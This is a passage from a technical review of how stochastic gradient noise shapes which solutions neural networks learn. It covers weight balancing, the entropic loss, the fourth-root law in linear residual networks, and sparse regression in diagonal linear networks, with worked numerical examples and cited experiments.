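Noise also weakens the modes that survive. The drift of ln w is s − w² − ηζ²/2. This must average to zero in the long run, so the average learned strength w² is s − ηζ²/2. The most likely strength is even lower, and is zero unless s exceeds 3ηζ²/2.

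Lowering the learning rate lowers the threshold, and some suppressed modes begin to grow. The further they have shrunk, the longer they take to recover. Suppose ηζ² is 1 before the drop and 0.1 after it, and a mode has strength 0.3. The logarithm of its size falls at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time before the drop and rises at 0.25 after it. Each step after the drop covers a tenth as much time, so undoing one step at the high learning rate takes eight steps at the low one. A longer first phase can therefore keep weak modes suppressed for the rest of training.

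Excluding weak modes helps if they are mostly chance correlations in the training data. In the simulations, the teacher had eight real modes, with strengths from 0.5 to 1, in a 64-dimensional space, and the other modes came from random errors in the 1,024 training examples. Students with more gradient noise had a higher training loss but did better on new data. However, the threshold depends only on strength, so it would also exclude weak modes that reflect a genuine pattern or a heuristic.

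### Training from saddle to saddle

Corlouer and colleagues studied closely related networks and found that noise changes much less. They started deep linear networks from very small weights, a setting in which training goes from saddle to saddle. The loss stays on a plateau near one saddle until a new mode grows, then falls quickly to the next plateau. In a two-layer network without noise, the learned strength m of a mode follows

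dm/dt = 2(s − m)m.

A mode that starts out tiny needs a time roughly proportional to 1/s to grow, so the network learns the strongest modes first.

With SGD, the modes appeared in the same order as under gradient descent on the full data, but they generally took longer to grow. They reached the same final strengths when there was no label noise. With label noise, the final strengths fluctuated around the teacher's values.

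The noise did reflect how far learning had progressed. Without label noise, its variance along a mode in a two-layer network is proportional to (s − m)²m², which is largest when the network has learned half of the mode's strength. In a four-layer network, the peak comes at 60%. Measurements during training agreed with these predictions, although the weights only roughly satisfied the assumptions behind them. So someone monitoring the noise could tell that the network was about to finish learning a mode, even though the noise did not influence which mode it learned.

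These findings don't contradict the threshold, because the experiments were far from it. Without label noise, a small weight can only grow, because along a mode of strength s the product xy is sx², which is never negative for any example. In the test with label noise, the noise variance was 0.1 and the learning rate was 0.005, which puts the threshold at 0.00025. The weakest mode had a strength of 0.4, which is 1,600 times the threshold. By comparison, Chen and colleagues' simulated student trained at a learning rate of 3.0 before the drop.

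The two studies also used different data. Corlouer and colleagues drew new examples at every step, so the data had no lasting chance correlations for the network to learn or the noise to suppress. Chen and colleagues' student trained on the same 1,024 examples throughout, and much of the benefit of collapse came from not fitting the errors in those examples.

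## Products of weights: how noise divides a function among layers

A deep network passes its input through successive layers, so its output depends on products of weights, and many sets of factors give the same product. Noise can change the function by switching off a neuron or a weak mode. It can also keep the function the same but change how the weights divide it among the layers.

The simplest example is a model that computes uvx from an input x. Every pair of weights with uv = 1 gives the same function, including (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−1, −1). Write w for the product uv and g for the slope of the batch loss with respect to w. By the chain rule, one step of SGD changes the weights to

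u′ = u − ηgv, v′ = v − ηgu.

### A quantity that only finite steps change

The quantity q = (u² − v²)/2 measures how unequal the two weights are. If the weights followed a batch's gradient continuously, u² and v² would change at the same rate, and q would stay constant whatever the batch. A finite step adds squared terms that do not cancel:

q′ = (1 − η²g²) q.

With η = 0.1 and g² = 1, each step removes 1% of q, so q halves in about 69 steps.

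Suppose u = 2 and v = 0.5, and the next batch has g = 1 or g = −1 with equal probability. The step moves the weights to (1.95, 0.3) or (2.05, 0.7). Their average is still (2, 0.5), but q falls from 1.875 to 1.856 in both cases. This happens because each step follows a straight line tangent to the curve of constant q, a hyperbola, and ends where q is closer to zero unless the step is very long. The step also changes the product to 0.585 or 1.435, which raises the loss, so later steps correct it. Nothing restores q, so the weights gradually move along the curve uv = 1 toward (1, 1).

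The two products average 1.01 rather than 1, because each batch moves both factors at once. Corlouer and colleagues calculated the corresponding shift for products of many layers, assuming the layers are already balanced.

Gradient descent on the full data also shrinks q, but only while the full-data gradient is nonzero. If g starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% at each step, q falls by about 5% in total. Label noise keeps the batch gradients nonzero after the model has fitted the data on average, so q continues to decay. If the model can fit every example exactly, q stops changing once the fit is complete.

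Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, worked out how large the steps can be. For a fixed product w, the mean of q² shrinks to zero if η²E[g⁴] < 2E[g²]. When g is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, the condition holds when ηs is below about 0.82.

The decay depends on the structure of SGD's noise. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) compares SGD with gradient descent plus independent Gaussian noise of equal strength in each weight. With that Gaussian noise, the difference between the squared weights wanders ever further from zero. In SGD, the same random g moves both weights, and the smaller weight gets the larger update.

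Conserved quantities such as q come from symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the function the same. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derived several conserved quantities for neural networks and showed how finite steps keep them from being exactly conserved. The product uv has the same rescaling symmetry as a ReLU neuron, whose conserved quantity is the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights.

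With several neurons, the decay also changes how their contributions combine. Suppose the model computes the sum of the products uₖvₖ, one for each neuron k. The same algebra shows that every difference uₖuₗ − vₖvₗ shrinks by the factor 1 − η²g². Once all of these differences are zero, the list of u's equals the list of v's or its negative, so all the products have the same sign. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this result striking. For example, two neurons that contribute +3 and −2 have the same total, and so the same loss, as two that contribute +½ each, but the first arrangement doesn't last under label noise.

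### The entropic loss

The entropic loss extends this calculation to any network. Take a smooth loss J with Hessian H. A single gradient step moves the weights by −η∇J. If the weights instead follow the gradient continuously for a time η, the gradient changes along the way, and they move by

−η∇J + (η²/2) H∇J,

up to terms of order η³. The continuous path can match the step if the loss has an extra term ηR, which adds −η²∇R to the movement. The two agree when ∇R = ½H∇J, and this is the gradient of ¼|∇J|². One step on J therefore matches continuous descent on J + (η/4)|∇J|².

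Applying this to the loss on one batch and averaging over batches gives

F = L + (η/4) E|∇L_B|² = L + (η/4)|∇L|² + (η/4B) Tr Σ,

where L_B is the loss on batch B of the same size B. The trace Tr Σ is the total variance of the single-example gradients, summed over all weights. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, call F the entropic loss and the push from its added terms the entropic force. On a manifold of minimisers, L is constant and ∇L is zero, so only the last term distinguishes between solutions.

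For the product model, the expected squared gradient is E[g²](u² + v²). For a given product uv, this is smallest when u and v are equal in size. The entropic force reduces q at a rate of ηE[g²]q per unit of time, which matches the exact calculation.

This penalty is proportional to the learning rate η, so lowering the learning rate weakens it and allows larger gradients. In a larger network, the image classifier ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the squared gradient did rise when the learning rate dropped after 100 epochs. A second drop at epoch 150 had little effect, which *Neural Thermodynamics* attributes to the learning rate already being very small.

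### The same term as an Itô correction

For a single weight, rewriting SGD's equation in Stratonovich form produced an explicit drift of −D′/2. Since D = ηΣ/(2B), this drift is minus the slope of the last term in F. The same identity holds for any number of weights if the equation describes each example's noise separately.

Let Gᵢ be the gradient on example i minus the average gradient over all N examples, and give each example its own independent Brownian motion Wᵢ:

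dθ = −∇L dt + √(η/(BN)) Σᵢ Gᵢ(θ) dWᵢ.

The sum runs over examples, and the noise covariance is (η/B)Σ, as before. Gess, Kassing and Konarovskyi (2023) proposed this kind of equation in *Stochastic Modified Flows, Mean-Field Limits and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. A single run has the same statistics under this equation as under the version with a matrix square root of Σ.

*The Smoluchowski-Kramers limit of stochastic differential equations with arbitrary state-dependent friction* (2014) gives the general rule for converting from Itô to Stratonovich form. For each source of noise, find how fast its noise vector changes as the weights move along that vector, then subtract half the sum of these changes from the drift. Here Gᵢ changes at the rate KᵢGᵢ, where Kᵢ is the matrix of its derivatives. Because Gᵢ is the gradient of a function, Kᵢ is symmetric, and KᵢGᵢ equals ½∇|Gᵢ|². The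 correction is therefore

−½ · (η/(BN)) Σᵢ ½∇|Gᵢ|² = −∇[(η/4B) Tr Σ].

This is exactly the batch-noise part of the entropic force. Gess and colleagues also add (η/4)|∇L|² to the loss in the drift, which reduces the error in averages from order η to order η². The Stratonovich form of this more accurate equation has drift −∇F, so it contains the whole entropic loss.

If SGD's original equation were interpreted in the Stratonovich sense, with −∇L as the entire drift, the ordinary chain rule would apply, and q could change only if the weights moved along its gradient, (u, −v). But every example's gradient is proportional to (v, u), which is perpendicular to (u, −v), so neither the loss nor the noise could change q, and two unequal weights would stay unequal. SGD's preference for balance therefore comes entirely from noise-induced drift.

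A modified update rule leads to the same conclusion without an SDE. The rule keeps g fixed and changes only the point in the step at which the weights multiplying g are evaluated. Evaluating them at the start multiplies q by 1 − η²g², evaluating them at the midpoint leaves q exactly constant, and evaluating them at the end divides q by 1 − η²g². For η = 0.1 and g² = 1, the three factors are 0.99, 1 and 1.0101. Under the anti-Itô rule, which evaluates the weights at the end, SGD would make unequal weights more unequal.

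Yang and Ziyin (2025), in *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics*, published this identity for conserved quantities. If C is such a quantity, they prove that gradient noise changes it at the rate

−(η/4B) ∇C · ∇Tr Σ.

This is the part of the entropic force that acts on C. Their proof uses the constraints that a symmetry places on the Hessian instead of a conversion between readings, and it covers only the directions in which a symmetry acts.

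In other directions, the division into drift and noise depends on how one writes the noise. Suppose two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, have uniform noise of unit strength. If the noise is written along fixed axes, the Stratonovich correction is zero. If it is written along axes that rotate by an angle cθ₁ as θ₁ changes, the motion in Itô's reading is the same Brownian motion, but converting to Stratonovich form produces a drift of −c/2 in θ₂, which the average of the rotating noise term cancels. The result for q does not depend on how one writes the noise, because SGD's noise acts only in directions that the examples' gradients span, and all of these are perpendicular to the gradient of q.

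Gess and colleagues show that the example-by-example form also correctly describes how two runs move relative to each other when they start from different weights and receive the same batches, while the version with a matrix square root does not.

The minimum of F does not always predict where SGD ends up, because the Stratonovich equation also contains a noise term. That noise can't change q, so the term can be ignored when predicting q. But for a single weight on a flat loss, F is lowest where the noise is weakest, and the particle in the box still spent 20% of its time in the noisy half.

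Shuffling brings SGD closer to descent on F. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derived the same squared-gradient penalty for SGD that uses every example once per epoch, and proved that the average path over an epoch stays close to descent on the modified loss. This agrees with the extra drift of −D′/2 for sampling without replacement. With this kind of sampling, the entropic force is a real average movement of the weights.

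### Equal noise instead of equal weights

For the product uv, balance means that the two weights have the same size. In larger networks, it means that the gradient noise is equal in a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Ziyin, Li and colleagues proved that each symmetry of this kind normally has one balance point, which SGD approaches from any starting point along the symmetry. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c divides the variance of the incoming gradient by c² and multiplies the variance of the outgoing gradient by c², so the two variances can be equal for only one value of c².

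Consider a linear neuron with 100 inputs and one output that has already learned the right function. If the inputs are independent with equal variance and the label noise is independent of them, the noise balances when the squared length of the incoming weights is 100 times that of the outgoing weight. Weight decay alone would make the two lengths equal. When both act, *Neural Thermodynamics* derives a compromise between any two layers i and j of a ReLU network:

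η (E|gᵢ|² − E|gⱼ|²) = 4γ (|Wᵢ|² − |Wⱼ|²).

Here gᵢ is the batch gradient for layer i, |Wᵢ|² is the sum of the layer's squared weights, and γ is the strength of weight decay, which adds γ times the sum of all squared weights to the loss. The gradients balance across layers when there is no weight decay, and the weights balance across layers when training is without noise or finite steps.

The balance point can also lie at infinity. For example, the weights before a normalization layer grow with every step unless weight decay stops them.

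Experiments support the theory in small networks. Ziyin, Li and colleagues trained two-layer linear networks from the same starting weights with SGD and with full-data gradient descent. SGD reached the predicted balance, while the solutions from full-data gradient descent were more than ten times further from it. They also trained a tanh network to reproduce 40 inputs, with noise of variance 5 in one target and variance 1 in the others. After 10,000 steps, the hidden layer's response to the data agreed with the linear theory under SGD but looked completely different under full-data gradient descent.

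Balancing can take a long time. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that conserved quantities change by at most order η²k over k steps of SGD. The constants measured in its experiments were small, so the quantities were approximately conserved. This is consistent with the other results. In the product model with g² = 1, lowering η from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the time for q to halve from 69 steps to about 693,000. A short run at a low learning rate will therefore keep most of its initial imbalance.

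### Learning the identity function

The clearest test of these ideas uses a task that seems trivial. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained linear residual networks to return their input unchanged. In a residual network, each layer adds its result to the signal it receives. Two such layers compute

f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The target for each input x was x plus random label noise.

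Setting W₁ and W₂ to zero solves the task. The full effects of the layers are M₁ = I + W₁ and M₂ = I + W₂, and any pair with M₂M₁ = I solves it equally well. The first layer can distort the signal in any reversible way, as long as the second undoes the distortion.

With one input, the solutions form the curve m₁m₂ = 1. The expected squared gradient on this curve is 4(m₁² + 1/m₁²) when the input and label noise have unit variance. It is 17 at m₁ = 2 and has a minimum of 8 at m₁ = ±1. Four SGD runs with η = 0.01 and batches of one example quickly reached the curve, then drifted slowly along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where they started.

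With d inputs, the entropic term on the manifold is

(ηd/B) [Tr(M₁ᵀM₁) + Tr(M₂ᵀΣ_ε M₂)],

where Σ_ε is the covariance of the label noise, scaled so that its average variance is 1. The first trace comes from the second layer's gradient, which grows with the signal that M₁ passes to it. The second comes from the first layer's gradient, because the label errors reach that layer through M₂. Since M₂ is the inverse of M₁, reducing one trace tends to increase the other. The minimum is at

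M₁ᵀM₁ = Σ_ε^(1/2).

If the noise is equally strong in every direction, M₁ must be orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects the signal without changing any lengths. All such matrices give the same entropic loss. Arditi and colleagues tested this with 16 inputs, η = 0.02, batches of 64, 16 random starting points and two million steps. The learned layers were nearly orthogonal but generally not close to the identity. Adding weight decay with γ = 0.01 brought them close to it.

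### The fourth-root law

Uneven label noise gives a more specific prediction. In a direction where the noise has variance λ, let a be the factor by which the first layer stretches the signal, known as a singular value. The entropic term for this direction is proportional to

a² + λ/a²,

and is smallest at a = λ^(1/4). A direction with 16 times the noise variance therefore has a singular value only twice as large. The network computes the same function as before, but its first layer amplifies the directions with noisier labels and its second layer shrinks them again. Such solutions can be sharper than other minimisers.

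Five runs with 16 inputs, η = 0.005 and batches of 16 closely followed the fourth-root law. The standard deviations across runs were smaller than the plotted points.

Weight decay weakens this pattern but does not remove it. It favours a = 1, so the selected value lies between 1 and λ^(1/4). With κ = ηd/B, the exact value solves

(γ + κ)a⁴ − γa³ + γa − (γ + κλ) = 0.

For λ = 4, the solution is 1.41 without weight decay, 1.31 when γ = κ and 1.11 when γ = 10κ. It stays above 1 however strong the weight decay is. The measured singular values agreed closely with this equation. Someone who found an amplified direction in such a network might conclude that the task requires it, although it reflects only the noise in the labels.

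### What happens in the middle layers

In deeper networks, the uneven pattern appears only in the first and last layers. With three layers, let C₁ = M₁ be the first layer and C₂ = M₂M₁ the product of the first two. Minimising the entropic loss makes both C₁ and C₂ stretch each direction in proportion to λ^(1/4). These stretches cancel in the middle layer, M₂ = C₂C₁⁻¹, leaving a rotation and an overall scale. The last layer must undo C₂, so its singular values are proportional to λ^(−1/4).

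All three patterns also appeared in six runs with 16 inputs, η = 0.02, batches of 64 and 1.5 million steps. Networks with four and five layers and eight inputs showed the same patterns in six runs at each depth. Ziyin, Li and colleagues had already derived this arrangement for deep linear networks that learn other functions. In their experiments on images of handwritten digits, the middle layers converged to equal norms even when they started with different norms.

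*Neural Thermodynamics* uses this arrangement to explain why separately trained networks often represent data in similar ways. If the middle layers only rotate and rescale the signal, every hidden layer represents the same relations between inputs. The paper proves that when two deep linear networks minimise the entropic loss without weight decay, any hidden layer of one represents the same relations as any hidden layer of the other. Very weak weight decay without noise divides the function differently among the layers, and the networks no longer agree in this way.

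Pairs of six-layer networks trained on differently transformed digit images showed the predicted alignment, including pairs with tanh activations. The paper also reports positive alignment between two large pretrained vision transformers. That comparison is weak evidence that gradient noise causes alignment, because the transformers learned from similar images, which could also make their representations similar.

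### Factoring each matrix

Changing how the program stores the weights can reverse the result. Arditi and colleagues replaced each weight matrix W with a product AB and trained A and B. The two-layer network could still represent the same functions. But at A = B = 0, every batch gradient is now zero despite the label noise, for the same reason as at a silent neuron. This is the only point on the manifold where the entropic term vanishes.

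They compared both versions in six runs for each kind of label noise, with 16 inputs, η = 0.02, batches of 64, 800,000 steps and no weight decay. The linear networks started from identical nonzero residual maps, and the ReLU networks started from the same matrices. The table gives the size of what the two layers added to the signal, relative to the input.

| Label noise | Network | Weights trained directly | Weights stored as products |
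|---|---|---|---|
| even | linear | 0.915 | 0.0016 |
| even | ReLU | 0.868 | 0.0028 |
| uneven | linear | 1.203 | 0.0016 |
| uneven | ReLU | 0.805 | 0.0030 |

All the networks learned the task, with errors of less than 1% of the input's size. Those with direct weights did so through two large contributions that cancelled, while in those with factored weights both contributions almost disappeared and the layers passed the signal on unchanged. The outcome therefore depends on the parametrization as well as the function, so a statement such as "SGD prefers simple solutions" is incomplete unless the parametrization is specified. The ReLU results suggest that the effect extends beyond linear networks, although the proof covers only linear ones.

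### Where the prediction fails

The predictions become less accurate when the inputs and the label noise are uneven along different axes. Arditi and colleagues tested this with two inputs. Both the inputs and the noise had a stronger and a weaker direction, with variances in a ratio of 3, 5 or 10. When the axes of the inputs and the noise lined up or were at right angles, the measured M₁ᵀM₁ agreed well with the prediction. At 45 degrees the errors were larger, and they increased with the ratio of the variances.

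These tests used eight runs, batches of eight and learning rates of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. The number of steps rose from 400,000 to 6.4 million as the learning rate fell, to allow the same amount of slow drift. The larger errors at 45 degrees remained at the smallest learning rate, so a large learning rate is unlikely to be their main cause. Arditi and colleagues leave the discrepancy unexplained, but it may come from the noise term that minimising F omits. Noise repeatedly pushes the weights off the manifold, and the loss pulls them back, though not necessarily to the same point. The conservation argument limits this movement in the product model but may not fix every direction that matters for larger matrices.

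Initialization also affects the result. With two or more inputs, the solutions form two separate pieces, only one of which contains transformations that include a mirror reflection. Moving between them along the manifold would require infinitely large weights. Runs with small starting weights generally ended in the piece that contains the identity, while larger starting weights led some runs to the piece with reflections. There, even weight decay could not produce the identity and instead favoured a reflection in a single direction.

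All these experiments used fresh examples at every step, a constant learning rate and no momentum. They provide strong evidence for the fourth-root law in the tested linear networks, but they don't establish when the entropic loss predicts the outcome of ordinary training.

### Choosing the bias in advance

If the parametrization determines which solutions SGD favours, an engineer could choose a parametrization to obtain a desired preference. Aladrah and colleagues do this with differentiable functions of a complex number ζ = u + iv. The real and imaginary parts of such a function have perpendicular gradients, so if the imaginary part is the model's weight, the real part is a conserved quantity that only finite steps can change. For example, ζ²/2 gives the product model again, since its real part is (u² − v²)/2 and its imaginary part is uv.

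The resulting preference can be estimated by assuming that the model's weight w adjusts much faster than the conserved quantity, which has settled at zero, and calculating the density of parameter volume at each value of w. For w = uv, this density is 1/|w|, which favours weights near zero and hence sparse models. The calculation treats equal volumes as equally likely, but SGD may spend different amounts of time in them if their gradient noise differs. The result is therefore a guide to the preferred values rather than a prediction of how often each occurs.

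They also designed a model whose weights tend toward −1 or +1. It uses the function ζ³ + 3ζ and takes half the imaginary part as the weight:

w = ½v(3u² − v² + 3).

At u = 0 and v = ±1, w equals ±1 and its derivatives with respect to u and v are zero, so every batch gradient is zero there. One step multiplies u by 1 − 3ηvg, and near v = 1 it multiplies the distance v − 1 by about 1 + 3ηg. If η = 0.1 and g is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the typical distance from (u, v) = (0, 1) halves about every 15 steps.

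The data can outweigh this preference. If the loss has an average slope m that pushes the weight away from +1, then +1 attracts the weight only when 3ηE[g²] exceeds 2m, according to a small-step estimate. A higher learning rate or noisier gradients would therefore make more weights binary, including some whose best value is not ±1.

Aladrah and colleagues tested the design on a model of magnetic spins, using it to recover the interactions between pairs of spins from the energies of their configurations. The design performed about as well as a model with a tuned explicit penalty that favoured binary weights. The true interactions were binary, so the design's built-in preference for binary weights matched the correct answer.

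## Sparse regression in diagonal linear networks

The choice among exact fits matters most when the data leave many coefficients undetermined. A linear regression with d inputs predicts β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, and with fewer examples than inputs, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit every example exactly. A diagonal linear network makes the same predictions but stores each coefficient as a product of two weights, β = uv, or equivalently as a difference of two squares,

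β = w₊² − w₋²,

where w₊ + w₋ = u and w₊ − w₋ = v. All the weights w₊ and w₋ start at the same value α, so every coefficient starts at zero. Researchers usually generate the data from a sparse truth, in which only a few coefficients are nonzero, and measure how close training comes to it.

### Why the size of the initial weights matters

The loss here is a quarter of the squared error. If r is the prediction error on one example and x is the input value whose coefficient is β, a step on that example multiplies w₊ by 1 − z and w₋ by 1 + z, where z = ηrx.

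For tiny steps without noise, the product w₊w₋ stays at α², and only the ratio w₊/w₋ changes. Its logarithm falls by 2z per step, so by the end of training it is a weighted sum of that input's values in the training examples. The weights in this sum are the same for every input. Writing cᵢ for the sum belonging to input i, the final coefficients are

βᵢ = 2α² sinh(cᵢ).

This is a form of mirror descent, in which the gradient acts on a transformed version of the coefficients, here arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²). The result is the exact fit that minimises

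Σᵢ [βᵢ arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) − √(βᵢ² + 4α⁴)].

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, credit this result to Woodworth and colleagues. When α is small, the expression behaves like the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and minimising it tends to give a sparse fit. When α is large, it behaves like the sum of their squares, and minimising it spreads the fit over many inputs.

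Suppose the only training example has inputs (1, 2) and answer 2, so any coefficients with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fit. Gradient flow ends at (0.39, 0.80) when it starts from α = 1, at (0.10, 0.95) from α = 0.1, and at (0.01, 0.995), which is nearly sparse, from α = 0.01. However, training from a small α is slow because it starts near a saddle point of the loss, where all the weights are zero.

### How batch noise shrinks the initial scale

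Pesme and colleagues show that SGD behaves like gradient flow from a smaller initialization. A finite step multiplies w₊w₋ by (1 − z)(1 + z) = 1 − z², the same factor by which label noise balanced the weights in the product model. In their SDE, the noise in each weight is proportional to that weight, with a relative variance of 4ηhL per unit of time, where L is the training loss and h is the mean square of the input. The noise vanishes at a perfect fit, where L = 0.

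In Itô's reading, this noise adds a drift of −2ηhL to the logarithm of each weight. The gradient and the noise have opposite signs in w₊ and w₋, so they cancel in the sum of the two logarithms, which leaves

d ln(w₊w₋) = −4ηhL dt.

By the end of training, the product has shrunk from α² to the square of an effective scale,

α_eff = α exp(−2ηh ∫L dt).

The noise still moves the ratio w₊/w₋, but only by combinations of the training examples, so the final coefficients minimise the same expression with α_eff in place of α. This change from α to α_eff comes entirely from noise-induced drift, as does the balancing of weights in the product model.

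A run that takes longer to fit the data accumulates more loss and ends with a smaller effective scale. When Pesme and colleagues compared two SGD runs from the same starting point, the run that accumulated more loss had lower error on new data.

They prove that, with high probability, the SDE converges to an exact fit given by this formula. The proof assumes that an exact fit exists, that the noise is spread evenly over the examples, and that the learning rate is small. (The high-dimensional equation for the same network instead assumes a fresh example at every step.) The limit on the learning rate is strict, with a factor of 400 in its denominator. With the largest permitted rate and the accumulated loss of gradient flow, the formula gives a reduction in α of less than 0.1%. The theorem establishes the direction of the effect, but the evidence that it can be large comes from simulations.

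Those simulations used 40 examples, 100 inputs and five nonzero coefficients, with the largest learning rate that still converged. For every initial scale tested, SGD predicted new data better than full-data gradient descent, and the paper reports a difference in sparsifying effect of more than an order of magnitude. To test the formula directly, the team ran SGD from α = 0.01, calculated α_eff from the recorded losses and started full-data gradient descent from α_eff. It reached approximately the same solution as SGD.

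### Label noise and the lasso

Label noise keeps shrinking the effective scale after the model has fitted the data. Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, analysed this for coefficients that can't be negative, each stored as a single square. At every step, the program adds fresh noise of variance v to all n labels. With δ = ηv/n, the logarithm of each coefficient descends the slope of

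mean squared error + δ Σᵢ hᵢβᵢ,

apart from random fluctuations. This is the objective of the lasso, a standard method for sparse regression that penalises the sizes of the coefficients. The programmer never wrote the penalty, which is the Itô correction from taking logarithms.

With one input of mean square 1, this equation is the same as the one for each mode of the two-layer linear student. If the true coefficient is b, the learned coefficient therefore averages b − δ/2, and it decays to zero if δ exceeds 2b. For many independent, normally distributed inputs, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues prove that training selects exactly the right inputs if δ is below about twice the smallest true coefficient, provided the irrelevant inputs don't resemble the relevant ones too closely. If δ is above about twice the largest true coefficient, every learned coefficient goes to zero. Between these limits,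 training may select the wrong inputs.

In their experiment with 40 examples, 100 inputs and four nonzero coefficients, neither SGD nor full-batch gradient descent recovered the true sparse solution without label noise. With label noise, both recovered it to within about 0.002, without needing tiny initial weights.

The penalty on each coefficient is proportional to hᵢ, so label noise can lead to a different sparse fit than a small start does. In the example with inputs (1, 2), the prediction error and the noise both cancel in the equation for 2 ln β₁ − ln β₂, which therefore rises at a constant rate of 2δ. Since the fit keeps β₁ bounded, β₂ must go to zero. Label noise therefore leads to (2, 0), whereas a small start without noise leads to (0, 1). Batch noise also shrinks the scale fastest for the largest inputs. Rescaling all inputs to the same mean square removes this difference.

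### Does the shape of the noise matter?

HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Shape Matters*, compared label noise with spherical noise, which is equally strong in every weight, whatever the weights' values. They proved that SGD with label noise can recover a sparse ground truth in three phases, starting from arbitrarily large weights. At a high learning rate, the noise shrinks all the weights. At a lower rate, the weights for the relevant inputs grow back while the others keep shrinking. Lowering the rate again removes the remaining error.

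Their proof requires label noise of at least d² times the square of the initial weights, where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs and initial weights of 1, that means label errors of about 10,000, when the correct labels may be close to 1. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues showed that far less noise is enough.

With spherical noise, the weights have no steady state if there are at most a third as many examples as inputs, even when the true coefficients are all zero. The exact fits with large weights occupy infinite volume, and noise of constant strength doesn't stop the weights from moving into that region. Label noise also did better than spherical noise when HaoChen and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 with large batches. Adding label noise improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the best-tuned spherical noise.

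Unlike label noise, spherical noise has a strength that doesn't depend on the weights, and it pushes them in directions that no training example's gradient could. Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus (2024), in *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD*, separated these differences by adding independent Gaussian noise to each weight, in proportion to the weight and to the square root of the loss. This noise also pushed the weights outside the directions of the training gradients, so the solution no longer minimised the original expression exactly. But it shrank the effective scale further, and in simulations it brought the network closer to the true sparse solution than SGD alone. The most important property of the noise in this model is apparently that it weakens as a weight approaches zero.

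### Large steps with and without noise

The factor 1 − z² also applies to full-data descent. Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, therefore worked with the discrete updates and needed no SDE. For each coefficient they define the gain as the sum of −ln|1 − z²| over all steps. If α is small, the penalty on |βᵢ| is proportional to

ln(1/α) + gainᵢ/2.

A large gain favours sparse fits if all coefficients share it equally, but if it is concentrated on the relevant coefficients, it penalises the ones that a sparse fit needs.

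Noise determines how evenly the gain is spread. Suppose three coefficients equal 1, the rest are zero, and there are 20 examples with independent standard normal inputs. At the start of training, the squared full-data gradient averages 1.2 for a relevant coefficient and 0.15 for an irrelevant one, a ratio of eight. The squared single-example gradient averages 5 and 3. In a simulation with 20 examples, 30 inputs and three relevant coefficients, Even and colleagues found that larger steps improved the predictions of SGD and worsened those of full-data gradient descent.

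The gain describes changes in the product w₊w₋, but large steps also distort the ratio. *Mind the Drift*, by Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), adds up this distortion as

ln|(1 + z)/(1 − z)| − 2z

per step and calls the total the drift. It is a discretisation effect that occurs even without noise, so it has nothing to do with noise-induced drift. For z = 0.1 a step adds 0.010 to the gain and only 0.0007 to the drift, but for z = 0.5 it adds 0.29 and 0.10.

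Unlike the gain, the drift changes sign with the gradient. As a relevant coefficient grows steadily from zero, the drift lowers the penalty on it and offsets part of its gain, as long as z stays between −1 and 1. If the steps are so large that the gradient alternates in sign, successive contributions to the drift cancel, but the gain keeps growing.

Sanyal and colleagues illustrate this with full-data gradient descent on three coefficients. The data have a sparse fit, (0, 0, 3.1), and a denser one, (2.19, 2.19, 0). At a learning rate of 0.3, training ended close to the sparse fit. At 0.4, it oscillated and gave more weight to the denser one. Stability explains the change, because descent can settle only where the learning rate times the largest curvature is below 2. That curvature is 6.2 at the sparse fit and 4.4 at the denser one, so at a learning rate of 0.4 the products are 2.5 and 1.8.

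The benefit that Even and colleagues found from noise at large step sizes depends on the problem and the batch size. In a larger test with 48 examples, 768 inputs and four relevant coefficients, full-data descent and SGD with batches of 12 both recovered the true coefficients poorly at an initial learning rate of 0.35. A modified update that shifts the gain toward coefficients with small gradients did much better. SGD may have failed partly because averaging over 12 of the 48 examples removes much of the noise that spreads the gain evenly.

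### When a sparse fit predicts better

In all these simulations, the researchers generated the answers from a few nonzero coefficients, so a preference for sparse fits matched the truth. The example with inputs (1, 2) shows how much error the preference can add when the true coefficients are not sparse. The table gives the average squared error on new data for three fits under each of three possible sets of true coefficients. The new inputs are uncorrelated, each with mean square 1.

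| Exact fit | Obtained with | Truth (0, 1) | Truth (2, 0) | Truth (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.8) | very large initial weights | 0.20 | 3.20 | 0.45 |
| (0, 1) | very small initial weights | 0 | 5.00 | 1.25 |
| (2, 0) | weak, persistent label noise | 5.00 | 0 | 1.25 |

When only one input matters, a sparse fit is perfect if it selects that input and the worst option if it selects the other. When both inputs matter, the dense fit is better than either sparse one. More examples reduce the risk of selecting the wrong input, but they don't make a sparse fit correct when both inputs matter.

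Strong noise can hurt accuracy even when the true coefficients are sparse, because it removes weak coefficients, just as it removed the student's weak modes. Suppose two inputs with mean square 1 have true coefficients of 3 and 0.4, all other coefficients are zero, and there is enough data to tell the inputs apart. With δ = 1, the lasso penalty reduces the first coefficient to 2.5 and removes the second. Lowering the learning rate by a factor of ten reduces δ to 0.1, and the coefficients settle around 2.95 and 0.35 once the smaller one has had time to recover.

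## Noisy labels: flat minima or sharp ones

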